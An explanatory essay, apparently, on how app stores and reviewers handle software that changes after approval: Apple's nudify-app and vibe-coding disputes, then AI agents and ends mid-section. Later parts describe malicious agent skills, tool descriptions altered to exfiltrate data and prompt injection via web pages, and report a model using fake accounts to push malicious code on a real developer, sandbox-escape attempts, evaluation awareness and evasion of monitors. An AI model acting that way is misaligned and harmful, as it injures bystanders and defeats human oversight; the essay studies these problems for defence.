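Strict punishments also make mistakes more harmful. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app review, criticising the recent termination of an AI photo app's developer, whom Apple had accused of manipulative or misleading behaviour. According to Shoemaker, Apple's letter identified no app, version, date or screenshot, and the developer had done none of the things it listed as examples.

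When Shoemaker worked at Apple, a separate fraud team decided on these terminations. He says the review department has issued them itself since about the middle of 2026, with no sign of outside oversight, so the people annoyed by a developer's repeated submissions may also judge whether that developer was dishonest. He has since left Apple and may not know about its internal checks. Either way, a developer who receives such a vague letter has little to respond to in an appeal.

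### The image apps behind rule 2.5.19

Apple's newest rule on apps that change followed months of reports about "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake naked or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of them in Apple's store in January 2026. The group then reported in *Dangerous by Design* that Apple and Google were directing users to such apps through search results, adverts and suggested search terms.

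In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The following month, the OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App* (2026) described Kromix, an app that generated fake nude images of real women, including prominent American politicians. Apple carried the app in its store, and Meta had approved and run adverts for it. Both companies acted only after journalists asked about it.

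Many of these apps did not need to hide what they do. The Tech Transparency Project found some by searching the stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". Others offer a general tool that people can misuse. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) describes a study in which Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 allowed nude face swaps with all four test images. More careful review could have caught such an app if the feature was already there, but an app that hides the feature from reviewers is a different problem.

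On 16 October 2026 Apple introduced rule 2.5.19, which covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and reveal harmful features after approval. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the penalties are removal from the store and possible expulsion from the developer programme. On the same day, Apple made apps that host or generate user content explicitly responsible for preventing and removing sexual images made without consent, including those made with AI.

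These changes prohibited little that was new. Apple acknowledged in its announcement that its guidelines already banned pornography and hidden features. It could also already expel developers for serious or repeated deception under Rule 2.3.1. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, describes the new rule as a restatement of the old ban and notes that Apple's announcement and the published guidelines do not match exactly. Tsai argues that Apple cannot defend against this kind of deception through review and can only punish it afterwards.

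AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, was already investigating a network of disguised apps and found records of 444 linked apps, though they had not all been available at once. 林 reports that 27 were in Google's store and 21 in Apple's on 11 September 2026. One app on Google Play offered to change a person's hairstyle or clothes. People who installed it from the store in the usual way saw those tools, but people who arrived through an advert on one of Meta's platforms could see a web page, inside the app, that made sexual images.

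Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the content of the websites they used, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. That may be correct, but the researchers' findings suggest that the forbidden content could already have existed when Apple reviewed the apps. A server that chooses which page to send could have shown reviewers an innocent version while sending other people the sexual one, so the apps would have appeared to follow the rules.

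In either case, the apps changed by loading a web page when a server decided to show it. Rule 2.5.19 gives Apple clear grounds for removing the apps, but it doesn't give reviewers a way to see a page that the server is withholding. To see it, Apple would have to test apps under more of the conditions in which people use them, including by following the adverts that promote them. Apple would have many to follow, because the researchers identified more than 84,000 adverts since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern.

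Apple removed 19 apps after journalists sent it the associated web domains, so the removals don't show that Apple had become better at finding such apps itself. The researchers had counted 21 in Apple's store five weeks before the new rule, so that count can't show whether the rule had any effect. A useful test would be to repeat the researchers' search at regular intervals and record how long each new app remained available.

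### Do the bans protect users or revenue?

Apple earns a commission on many digital purchases made in iPhone apps. Its guidelines generally require apps to use its payment system when they sell extra features, game levels or subscriptions. If an app could download any code, it could become a rival store and sell software without paying Apple. Critics therefore object that a ban on new code protects Apple's revenue as well as users.

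The first version of rule 4.7 gives them some support. A host app could not offer other developers' software in anything resembling a store. The software had to be free or sold through Apple's payment system, and its developers had to join Apple's developer programme. The restriction to functions available on an ordinary web page, however, has an obvious security purpose. In November 2025 Apple offered a reduced commission of 15% on qualifying purchases in mini apps, so it has a financial interest in which mini apps it permits and how they take payment.

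A related objection is that the stores profit from apps they should remove. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that the image apps identified in January had earned more than $117 million, of which Apple and Google take a share. At commission rates of 15% to 30%, their combined share would be about $18 million to $35 million. That gives the companies a motive to enforce their rules slowly but does not show that they acted on it. The sum is also small next to their total revenue, and the damage to their reputations may have outweighed it.

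The stores reply that they can't enforce safety rules without controlling how people get apps. ACT (2022), a trade association that receives funding from Apple, opposed a US bill that would have required Apple to let people install apps and app stores from elsewhere, arguing that it would interfere with the enforcement of almost all of Apple's guidelines on third-party apps. The argument is reasonable for content rules, but the iPhone's signature checks and sandbox could still protect users whichever store supplied the app.

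Apple's arrangements in the European Union and Japan help separate the two motives. People there can install some iPhone apps from other stores after a more limited Apple review called Notarization. Apple still applies its bans on downloaded code and hidden features to those apps, but not its rule requiring in-app purchases or its ban on pornography. If the ban on downloaded code existed only to protect App Store sales, Apple would have less reason to apply it to those apps. It would still have some reason, because Apple's *Latest News* announced a 5% commission, from October 2026, on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store in the EU.

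Chrome is a better comparison because Google closed its store's payment system in 2021 and takes no commission on what extensions earn, yet bans remote code more strictly than Apple does. Critics who accused Google of using Manifest V3 to weaken ad blockers, which threaten its advertising business, were mainly objecting to a separate limit on how extensions filter web traffic. A company can therefore have good security reasons to ban downloaded code even when it has no commission to protect.

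## How have stores treated apps that write code with AI?

Apple's ban on downloaded code works best against developers who hide new features from its reviewers. It is harder to apply to "vibe coding" apps, which openly create new software. The user describes a program in ordinary language, an AI model writes the code, and the app shows the program running. The user can ask for changes, then publish the result as a website or submit it to an app store.

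Suppose a driver finds our parking app too complicated and asks a vibe coding app for a simple timer with large numbers. A few minutes later, the timer is running on the driver's phone. Neither Apple's reviewers nor the people who made the vibe coding app have ever seen it.

### From blocked updates to a settlement

A startup called Anything launched its vibe coding app for the iPhone in November 2025. Apple approved it, then began blocking its updates in December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Replit, a larger company valued at $9 billion, released an update in January but could not release another for four months.

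The dispute became public in March 2026, when The Information reported that Apple was holding back updates to Replit and a similar app, Vibecode, until their developers made changes. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, Replit would have to open generated programs in an external browser instead of inside its own app. Reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its updates if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. In the meantime, Replit fell from first to third among free developer tools, which it blamed partly on the missing updates.

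Anything's developers also tried the browser solution. Apple rejected that update and removed the whole app on 26 March. The developers later said Apple had rejected all four technical approaches they tried, according to 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*. After the removal, they rebuilt the main part of their service inside iMessage, Apple's messaging app, Gadget Hacks reported. The iPhone app returned on 3 April, and its makers celebrated with a weekend programming contest. By Monday it was gone again, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*.

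In early May, several startups complained to the Financial Times that Apple was enforcing its rules erratically. "We're in the dark," said Dhruv Amin, a co-founder of the startup Anything, according to PYMNTS's *Apple’s Vibe Coding App Curb Leaves Startups Frustrated*. Apple replied that its review process protects users' privacy and security.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on 15 May that the company had "worked things out with Apple" and published an update. Neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026). Gadget Hacks reported that Vibecode still could not release updates in April, and it is not clear whether Vibecode later reached a similar agreement.

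MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) relays a report that Apple was designing a system to admit apps with AI agents and coding tools while keeping its security and privacy standards. But the guideline changes that MacRumors listed in June covered low-quality apps, users' content and spam, not rule 2.5.2. Rule 2.5.19, which Apple added in October, covers apps that deceive reviewers, and nobody had accused these developers of that.

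By December, Anything was closing its app-building service. It had spent the $19.5 million it had raised, according to *Anything, une start-up de vibe-coding dont la valorisation atteignait autrefois 100 M$*. Losing its place in Apple's store probably hurt the company, but may not have been the main cause of the closure. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reports that two other vibe coding startups, Mocha and Rocket, were also shutting down.

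### Why the browser mattered

An iPhone app can open a web page in a browser such as Safari or in a web view, which is a browser window embedded in the app. Social media apps often open links in web views. Replit argued that its previews were no different, because the generated code ran in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the app only displayed the result. Apple's reviewers initially rejected this argument, according to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*.

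The driver's timer could be identical in the app's preview and in Safari. However, rule 2.5.2 restricts what an app does, and Futurism's *Vibe Code Red* explains that using an app's preview function means downloading and executing code. If the timer opens in Safari instead, Safari runs it, and Apple has never promised to review the web. In its guidelines, Apple even directs developers who dislike the store's rules to the open internet.

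An external browser can also be safer than a web view inside the app. A developer can connect a web view to the app's own functions, so a page shown there might obtain a location that the driver had agreed to share only with the app. Safari keeps the page separate from the app that opened it. But Apple has always allowed web pages inside apps, and there is no sign in the reports of the dispute that Replit's previews had any special access. If they had none, moving the timer to Safari would do little to protect the driver and would mainly make clear that the timer was not part of the app Apple had approved.

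Bitrig, another vibe coding app, gives generated programs much more access. It runs them on the iPhone through its own interpreter for Swift, Apple's programming language. Tsai, in *Bitrig for iOS Early Access*, quotes the app's makers saying that these programs can read health data and send notifications. Tsai liked the idea but did not understand how the app complied with Apple's guidelines.

| Where the generated program runs | What it can reach | Apple's known response |
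|---|---|---|
| In a web view inside the app | What a web page can reach, plus anything the app shares with it | Held back Replit's updates |
| In an external browser | What a web page can reach | Signalled approval for Replit but rejected Anything's update |
| In an interpreter inside the app | In Bitrig, many of the iPhone's own functions | Delayed Bitrig's updates |
| As a separate app from the App Store | Whatever the user permits | Reviews it like any other app |

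### Did Apple apply an old rule evenly?

Apple said it had no rule against vibe coding and was enforcing existing rules. It also said it had explained the violations to the developers, including in three phone calls over two months, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple pushing back on ‘vibe coding’ iPhone apps, developers say* (2026).

The rule is old, and so are arguments about applying it to programming tools. Tsai (2026), in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, lists earlier disputes over Pythonista, an app for writing Python programs, and iDOS, an emulator for old PC software. The wording also supports Apple's position, because the ban on code that adds or changes features ends with "including other apps", and a newly generated timer is arguably another app.

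Apple also cited its developer licence, which seems to favour the developers. The licence allows an app to download scripts unless they add features inconsistent with the app's "intended and advertised purpose". Replit is advertised as a tool for making programs, so a timer made at the user's request fits that purpose. The same preview could therefore break the guideline but comply with the licence.

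The claim that Apple applied the rule evenly has less support. Vercel's v0, which has similar functions, continued to receive updates. Other vibe coding apps were still in the store when Apple removed Anything, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*. Apple also rejected Anything's browser previews after indicating that Replit could satisfy it with the same change. These decisions show why other developers could not work out what would pass, but they don't prove that Apple treated like cases differently, because the apps may have differed in ways that the companies have not made public.

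Tsai asked why Apple was blocking only updates if the apps broke longstanding rules. One possible answer is that Apple does most of its checking when a developer submits a new version, so a reviewer may notice a problem that an earlier one missed. But while Apple held back Replit's updates, people could still use the disputed previews in the existing version, so blocking the updates did not protect users from any danger the previews posed.

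Press accounts disagree about what Apple objected to. heise's *Vibe-Coding* suggests that Apple objected less when a generated program stayed inside the app and the user couldn't export it. A developer who relied on that account would have kept the in-app preview, which Apple reportedly asked Replit to remove.

### Code the user asked for

Anything's developers argued that rule 2.5.2 exists to stop malicious apps from downloading code that changes their behaviour after review. The developer of Collect Cards chose the new code and hid it from reviewers, whereas the user of a vibe coding app decides what to make, and a reviewer can test the feature by asking for a program. The makers of iSH had proposed a similar distinction between code the developer sends and code the user supplies.

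The main part of rule 2.5.2 makes no such distinction, so this argument rests on the rule's purpose. The exception for educational apps comes closer to making it, because it depends partly on whether users can see and edit the code. Bitrig's App Store listing describes it as a way to "learn to vibe code Swift apps", and users can edit anything it generates. This may be an attempt to qualify for the exception. However, the exception does not allow an app to use the downloaded code for other purposes, and a driver who relies on the timer every morning is using it for more than learning to program.

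A less obvious rule, 1.2.1, may help the developers more. It covers apps in which "creators" who are not developers make things for other users. Apple treats these creations, which can include casual games, as user content if they don't change the host app's core features. The host must filter offensive material and respond to complaints. A generated timer could fit this description, but Apple says such creations are not native apps, so the rule would probably exclude the apps Bitrig generates.

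It matters who asked for the code, but a user's request is little evidence that the code is safe. Someone who types a command into iSH has chosen that command, whereas the driver has specified only a timer with large numbers. The model determines everything else, perhaps in hundreds of lines that the driver cannot read. A mistake in that code could expose the driver's data.

The developer also keeps a good deal of control. A vibe coding company chooses the model and its standing instructions, and can often change both on a server without submitting an update. If it made the model add location tracking to every program, the code for the driver's timer would include tracking the driver never requested. The driver's request also doesn't cover anyone else. If the driver shares the timer with a thousand strangers, they are running software whose contents they neither chose nor checked.

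### Was Apple protecting its store?

Vibe coding apps help people make web apps, which run outside the App Store and earn Apple no commission. Vibe coding apps also compete with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, to which Apple had recently added coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gene Burrus, a competition lawyer, told The Information that Apple had a history of blocking apps that created competition on its platform. David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that security was not a good reason for the restrictions, but his firm backs Replit and so has a financial interest in the outcome.

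The changes Apple requested partly support the critics. Opening Replit's previews in a browser would make the app less convenient, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making web apps, and users might even get used to running them outside the store. Apple would be unlikely to request this if it mainly wanted to suppress web apps.

The request to Vibecode is harder to explain as a safety measure. Writing code for a separate iPhone app does not change the app that writes it, and Apple can review the new app when someone submits it. Apple might have had a security reason if Vibecode also ran these programs on the phone with access to the phone's functions, but the reports do not say whether it did. On the other hand, Anything's founder said people had used Anything to publish thousands of apps in the App Store, where Apple can earn commission on their sales.

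Aaron Tilley, one of the reporters who broke the story, thought Apple's motives might be less sinister than they looked. He cited Bitrig's view, in The Information, that the rules were written for a different age and needed revision. Outdated rules alone could explain much of the inconsistency, but they do not rule out a commercial motive.

Coverage of the dispute reports no similar action by Google. Google has less reason to object, because its Android policy exempts JavaScript that runs in a web page from its ban on downloaded code. An app could therefore preview a web-based timer, as long as the timer broke no other policy. Downloading a compiled version from the developer's server would break the ban. Google may have settled disputes privately, so the lack of reports does not show that every such app passed without trouble.

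### When the feature is making new software

If every generated program counts as a new feature, Apple must review each one before a vibe coding app can show it to the user. The driver might change the size of the numbers, move a button and add a sound before the timer was right. Even if Apple reviewed each version in under a day, as it usually does, a few minutes of adjustments could take most of a week.

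Apple could instead treat an app's ability to make software as a single feature and approve it once. The driver could then adjust the timer freely, but almost nothing the app produced would count as a new feature. The developers of Collect Cards could have called their product a vibe coding app and had it "generate" a pirate streaming service whenever someone typed "films".

To allow the timer but keep out the streaming service, Apple would need to consider more than whether the code is new. It could limit what generated programs can access, require developers to disclose any code they add, and set stricter conditions for programs that users share. Reviewers could check some of this in advance, for example by confirming that previews have no access to the app's permissions. They still couldn't check what each program would do within those limits, and a generated web page, like any other,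 could imitate a bank's login screen.

Apple tells developers in its guidelines that "new apps presenting new questions may result in new rules at any time." It settled privately with Replit, so other developers cannot tell which limits, if any, Replit accepted.

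## How far does the comparison with AI agents hold?

A vibe coding app writes a program and leaves the user to run it, whereas an AI agent can act on what it writes or reads within the same task. Suppose the makers of our parking app turn it into an agent. A driver asks it to arrange parking for a day in another city, and it finds a car park, reads the terms, pays, and later disputes a fine by email.

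### What is fixed and what arrives later

A reviewer approving an AI agent can record its model version, its developer's standing instructions, and the tools it may call, such as payment and email. These correspond to the package a developer submits for app review. But most of what determines the agent's actions when it runs arrives after approval, and each of these later inputs resembles one of the ways an app can change after review.

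| What arrives after approval | Closest route for apps | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Code generated on the device | The model produces a plan of action, which may contain no code |
| Text the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email | New paths through approved code | Nobody has to plant a flaw first |
| Memory, meaning notes the agent keeps from earlier tasks | Server-side switches | The agent writes the setting itself |
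| A connector's descriptions of its tools | Scripts and hot patches | The sender is often a third party |
| A new skill | Downloaded code, or a script if the skill is only text | The agent needs no separate engine to follow the text |
| A new version of the model | Downloaded code | It replaces the engine, which a hot patch leaves alone, and often does so on another company's server |

The comparison holds fairly well for retrieved text, because outside data can put an agent's approved steps into a harmful order, as with the news reader that Wang's team built. The parking agent has approved tools for reading the driver's email and for sending messages, and a sentence on a web page could lead it to use one after the other. The agent's memory works rather like the group assignment in Meta's two-version app, which the phone stored and read at the next launch. If the agent notes down the wrong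 bank account for a car park today, it may pay that account next month.

A calculator uses none of these routes, and a store can ban downloaded code without making most apps useless. But an agent that took in no new requests or web pages could do nothing for the driver. Its developer can keep some things fixed, such as the model version for as long as the company running the model allows, but the requests and retrieved text have to keep changing.

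### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their messages, personal data and financial accounts. They can extend it with skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill there required a single file and an account more than a week old.

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. By 5 February another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Many of the skills installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *ASTELD* (2026) also cites a wider scan that found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. It credits that scan to the security company Bitdefender, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) credits the figure of 824 to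 Koi.

Other audits found far fewer malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills and judged 49 likely to be malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in an old copy of the whole marketplace, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
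| The wider scan | over 10,700 | at least 824 | about 8% |
| Antiy's attribution | not stated | at least 1,184 | – |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely" | 2% |
| *Technical Report* | a past copy of ClawHub | 76 confirmed by hand | – |

Koi and *ClawdPwned* examined similar numbers of skills, but Koi's share of malicious skills is six times as high. They used different criteria and may have looked at different dates, before and after some skills were removed. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared several automated scanners and found that they disagreed, so scanning doesn't resolve the difference. The shares are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. The twelve accounts Antiy identified had published an average of nearly 100 malicious skills each, and a few developers similarly accounted for most of the malicious Chrome extensions.

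Few of these skills needed to change after approval, since ClawHub had hardly any review to evade. They are better evidence of what happens when a store checks almost nothing. However, many did keep the harmful part outside the package, as Poeplau's team had done to get past antivirus products. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) told the user or the agent to install other software first, falsely claiming it was required.

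*ASTELD* describes the campaign as a new class of attack, in which ordinary sentences replace malicious code. *MalSkillBench* disagrees, and has the better evidence. Most of its 703 skills came from a few large campaigns that adapted familiar tricks from software packages. It did find two skills whose text redefined the agent's identity and purpose. Such attacks may be more common than the sample suggests, because scanners built to recognise malware can miss attacks written in plain English.

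The campaign continued after Koi's announcement. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an account that published two more skills with the same malware on 17 May 2026, over three months later.

### Connectors that change after approval

A connector gives an agent access to tools that run elsewhere, such as a car park's booking system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling tools. The agent requests a list of tools, and the connector returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs. The model uses the descriptions to choose which tool to call. Whoever runs the connector can therefore change the text the model receives without changing the agent.

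*MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed. A tool that supplied daily trivia still appeared to do so after a modification made it send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a test user approved a tool that listed the files in a folder. When the agent requested the list of tools again in the same session, the connector returned a different description. The protocol did not signal the change or require the user to approve the tool again. The paper also showed that some text can reach the model without appearing in the approval window. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that the programs people use to run agents did not alert them to such changes. The protocol has no check on tool descriptions equivalent to the iPhone's signature check.

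Nobody has counted how often this happens in practice. The protocol's public registry, where developers list their connectors, does not keep versions of the tool descriptions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 connectors, but its data covered only the listing's own text, the package names and the server addresses, so they would not show a change in what the tools did.

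Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 connectors in the registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of those observed for long enough never changed. These descriptions are blurbs of up to 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The percentages also include ordinary maintenance, so they don't directly measure attacks. The same is true of the version counts in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which gathered 9,273 past versions of 515 connectors, or about 18 each.

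*ProbeID* (2026) tests behaviour more directly, by calling 59 tools across 18 connectors and comparing their replies over time. After 24 hours, four tools behaved differently, but three of these belonged to a weather service, whose answers should change. The researchers then had to reinstall four connectors. They used the same versions as before, but three more tools replied differently because the connectors did not specify an exact version of a software library they relied on. Only the wording of error messages had changed, which would have done no harm, but an approval that named the connector's version would have missed the change.

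Connectors can also disappear between one check and the next. Of 464 connectors that *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed in one scan, 193 were missing from the next, three days later, though some may only have been offline temporarily. The paper also audited 414 connectors that were reachable over the internet in July 2026, and reported suspicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 47 (11%).

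### Chatbots that break the rules without changing

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions written by their creators. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to test whether these GPTs comply with OpenAI's usage policies. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 58.7% did not. Some helped with academic cheating, some entered into romantic relationships with users, and others gave sensitive cybersecurity instructions. Some of them are no longer in the store.

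This failure differs from that of Collect Cards. A custom GPT can break the policy on the day it is published, and a reviewer who asked it the right question would find out. The figure also may not apply to the whole store, since violations are easy to provoke in those three subjects. A more representative test is possible. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), a study of copyright and privacy problems, grouped 100,000 custom GPTs by popularity, picked 10,000 at random from the groups, and used software to question them through the ordinary chat window. Chatbots therefore take much less work to sample than browser extensions, which researchers had to check by hand.

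Testing one rule at a time misses errors that appear when several rules apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine models as company chatbots, using requests to which several company rules applied. The models made errors on 33.1% of these requests, and did much better when the same rules came up singly. When a chatbot erred, it usually either gave the customer what it should have or withheld what it should have, but did not do both. Our parking agent might have to explain how to dispute a fine without promising that the dispute will succeed. With 20 such rules there are 190 pairs to test, and combinations of three or more add to that number.

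### Harm that nobody intended

The developers of Collect Cards knew what their app would become, and Epic chose the morning its payment option appeared. With an AI agent, there may be no one who knows or decides in advance what the software will do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5. During the test the model attacked real people who had no part in it. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

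*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

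A hacking test invites attacks, so we can't use this incident to estimate how often a parking agent would injure a stranger. But the problem also occurs outside such tests. Anthropic wrote in its own assessment of Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

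The app stores rely heavily on identity checks and the threat of expulsion, which deter developers from deceiving reviewers. These measures are less effective when the developer did not expect the harm, although a developer who fears expulsion may test an agent more carefully. Apps can also cause harm by accident, as the advertising library with unprotected updates nearly did, but its maker had faulty code to correct, while an agent may cause harm without any faulty code.

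### Text that acts as an instruction

A car park's web page might list its prices and then say that visitors must pay a deposit into a certain bank account. The parking app would display this instruction or ignore it. The agent's model processes the prices and the instruction in the same way, and the agent may send the money. Researchers call this prompt injection when someone wrote the text to redirect the agent.

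A reviewer can see whether an app contains an engine for running scripts, but an agent's model serves as an engine for every text it processes. A checker might prove that the parking app only displays the server's reply, but nobody could prove this for an agent, because its job is to act on the reply. *ClawHub Security Signals* similarly concludes that an inspector of skills has to consider what the text is for and what data it would move, as well as any code, because an agent acts on the documentation it reads.

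Models can learn to resist prompt injection. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an independent prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The test measures how often attacks succeed, whereas the iPhone's rule against running unsigned machine code applies even to attacks that no tester has thought of.

### The same input, different actions

A language model can respond differently to the same request because it builds its output piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from several likely ones. Two runs of the same task can therefore diverge early and end in different actions. A tester can fix the random choices to make a run repeatable, but a slightly different request may still lead to different actions.

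In one test, AISI instructed a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to get out of a simulated sandbox. The model refused in 64% of runs and went ahead in the others, according to the news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Some of the variation could come from differences in set-up between runs. But if an agent did refuse one identical request 64% of the time, a reviewer who tried it once would probably see a refusal. The chance of seeing only refusals would be about 11% in five tries (0.64⁵) and about 1% in ten.

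Rare mistakes matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, a task of 500 steps will contain at least one such mistake about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A reviewer who tests the steps separately could easily approve the agent.

### When the model suspects a test

The developers of Collect Cards had to write its location check. A model can learn to recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, without anyone writing such a check. A reviewer then has no instruction to find.

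AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result. The finding matters beyond the organisations with access to Mythos because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, is generally available as Fable 5.2.

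Anthropic tried to measure that second point in its audits. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That criticism seems fair, because a "concrete choice" might be anything from mentioning the test to abandoning an attack.

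Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Suppose an agent passes all 1,000 of its tests, but considers in 960 of them that it may be in a test. If all 1,000 resemble ordinary use, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 0.3%. If only the other 40 resemble ordinary use, the upper limit is about 7%. Even those 40 may not resemble ordinary use, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

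A model may behave better in a test than in use, but it may also misjudge which of the two it is in, and a mistake in either direction can make it behave worse. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Collect Cards, by contrast, never mistook a phone registered in Brazil for one in California.

### What may carry over from tests to use

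Tests of a model arguably reveal more than tests of a deceptive app, because training gives a model general tendencies and the same trained model runs in the test and in the driver's agent. Its developer can't attach a pirate streaming service to it for users in one country without changing something else. If a model is careful with money in a thousand varied tests, it will probably be careful with the driver's money too.

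Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company thinks.

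All of this evidence comes from a company assessing its own products, or from someone who works there. The Sonnet result also may not hold for models that suspect tests more often. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests after the July incident. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the newer models were trained better, which would be good for users, or merely noticed the test. If they noticed the test, the improvement might disappear in use.

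Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation isn't real, because it may reason the same way in a real one. There is no comparable rule for interpreting good behaviour. Good behaviour in tests is still some evidence about a model, though it was no evidence about Collect Cards.

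The other argument for optimism is that an agent can leave a log of every tool it called, often with text in which it worked out what to do. Few apps leave a record this readable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how people can use an agent's actions, outputs and other evidence to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then step in. The parking agent's log would show which web page it had read before it paid the wrong account.

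The record of an agent's actions is more reliable than its written reasoning, which is becoming less complete because models can do more without it. According to ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while the best model tested earlier had managed problems of about six minutes. The reasoning can also mislead, as it did when Mythos 5 gave bad grounds for treating real people as simulated. But AISI also found that recent models could more often get past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

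AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A payment to the wrong account is hard to hide. But the log exists only once the agent is in use, so it can't inform the decision to approve the agent. After that, the approver will see the log only if whoever runs the agent passes it on.

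## What do laws and certification schemes ask of systems that change after approval?

Some laws require companies to record what an approved product does, show those records to the authorities, and seek a new approval for specified later changes. The European Union's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices are two detailed examples, though neither has a separate category for AI agents. Singapore, the US standards institute and a private certifier have started work specifically on agents, but none of it is binding.

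### What the EU approves

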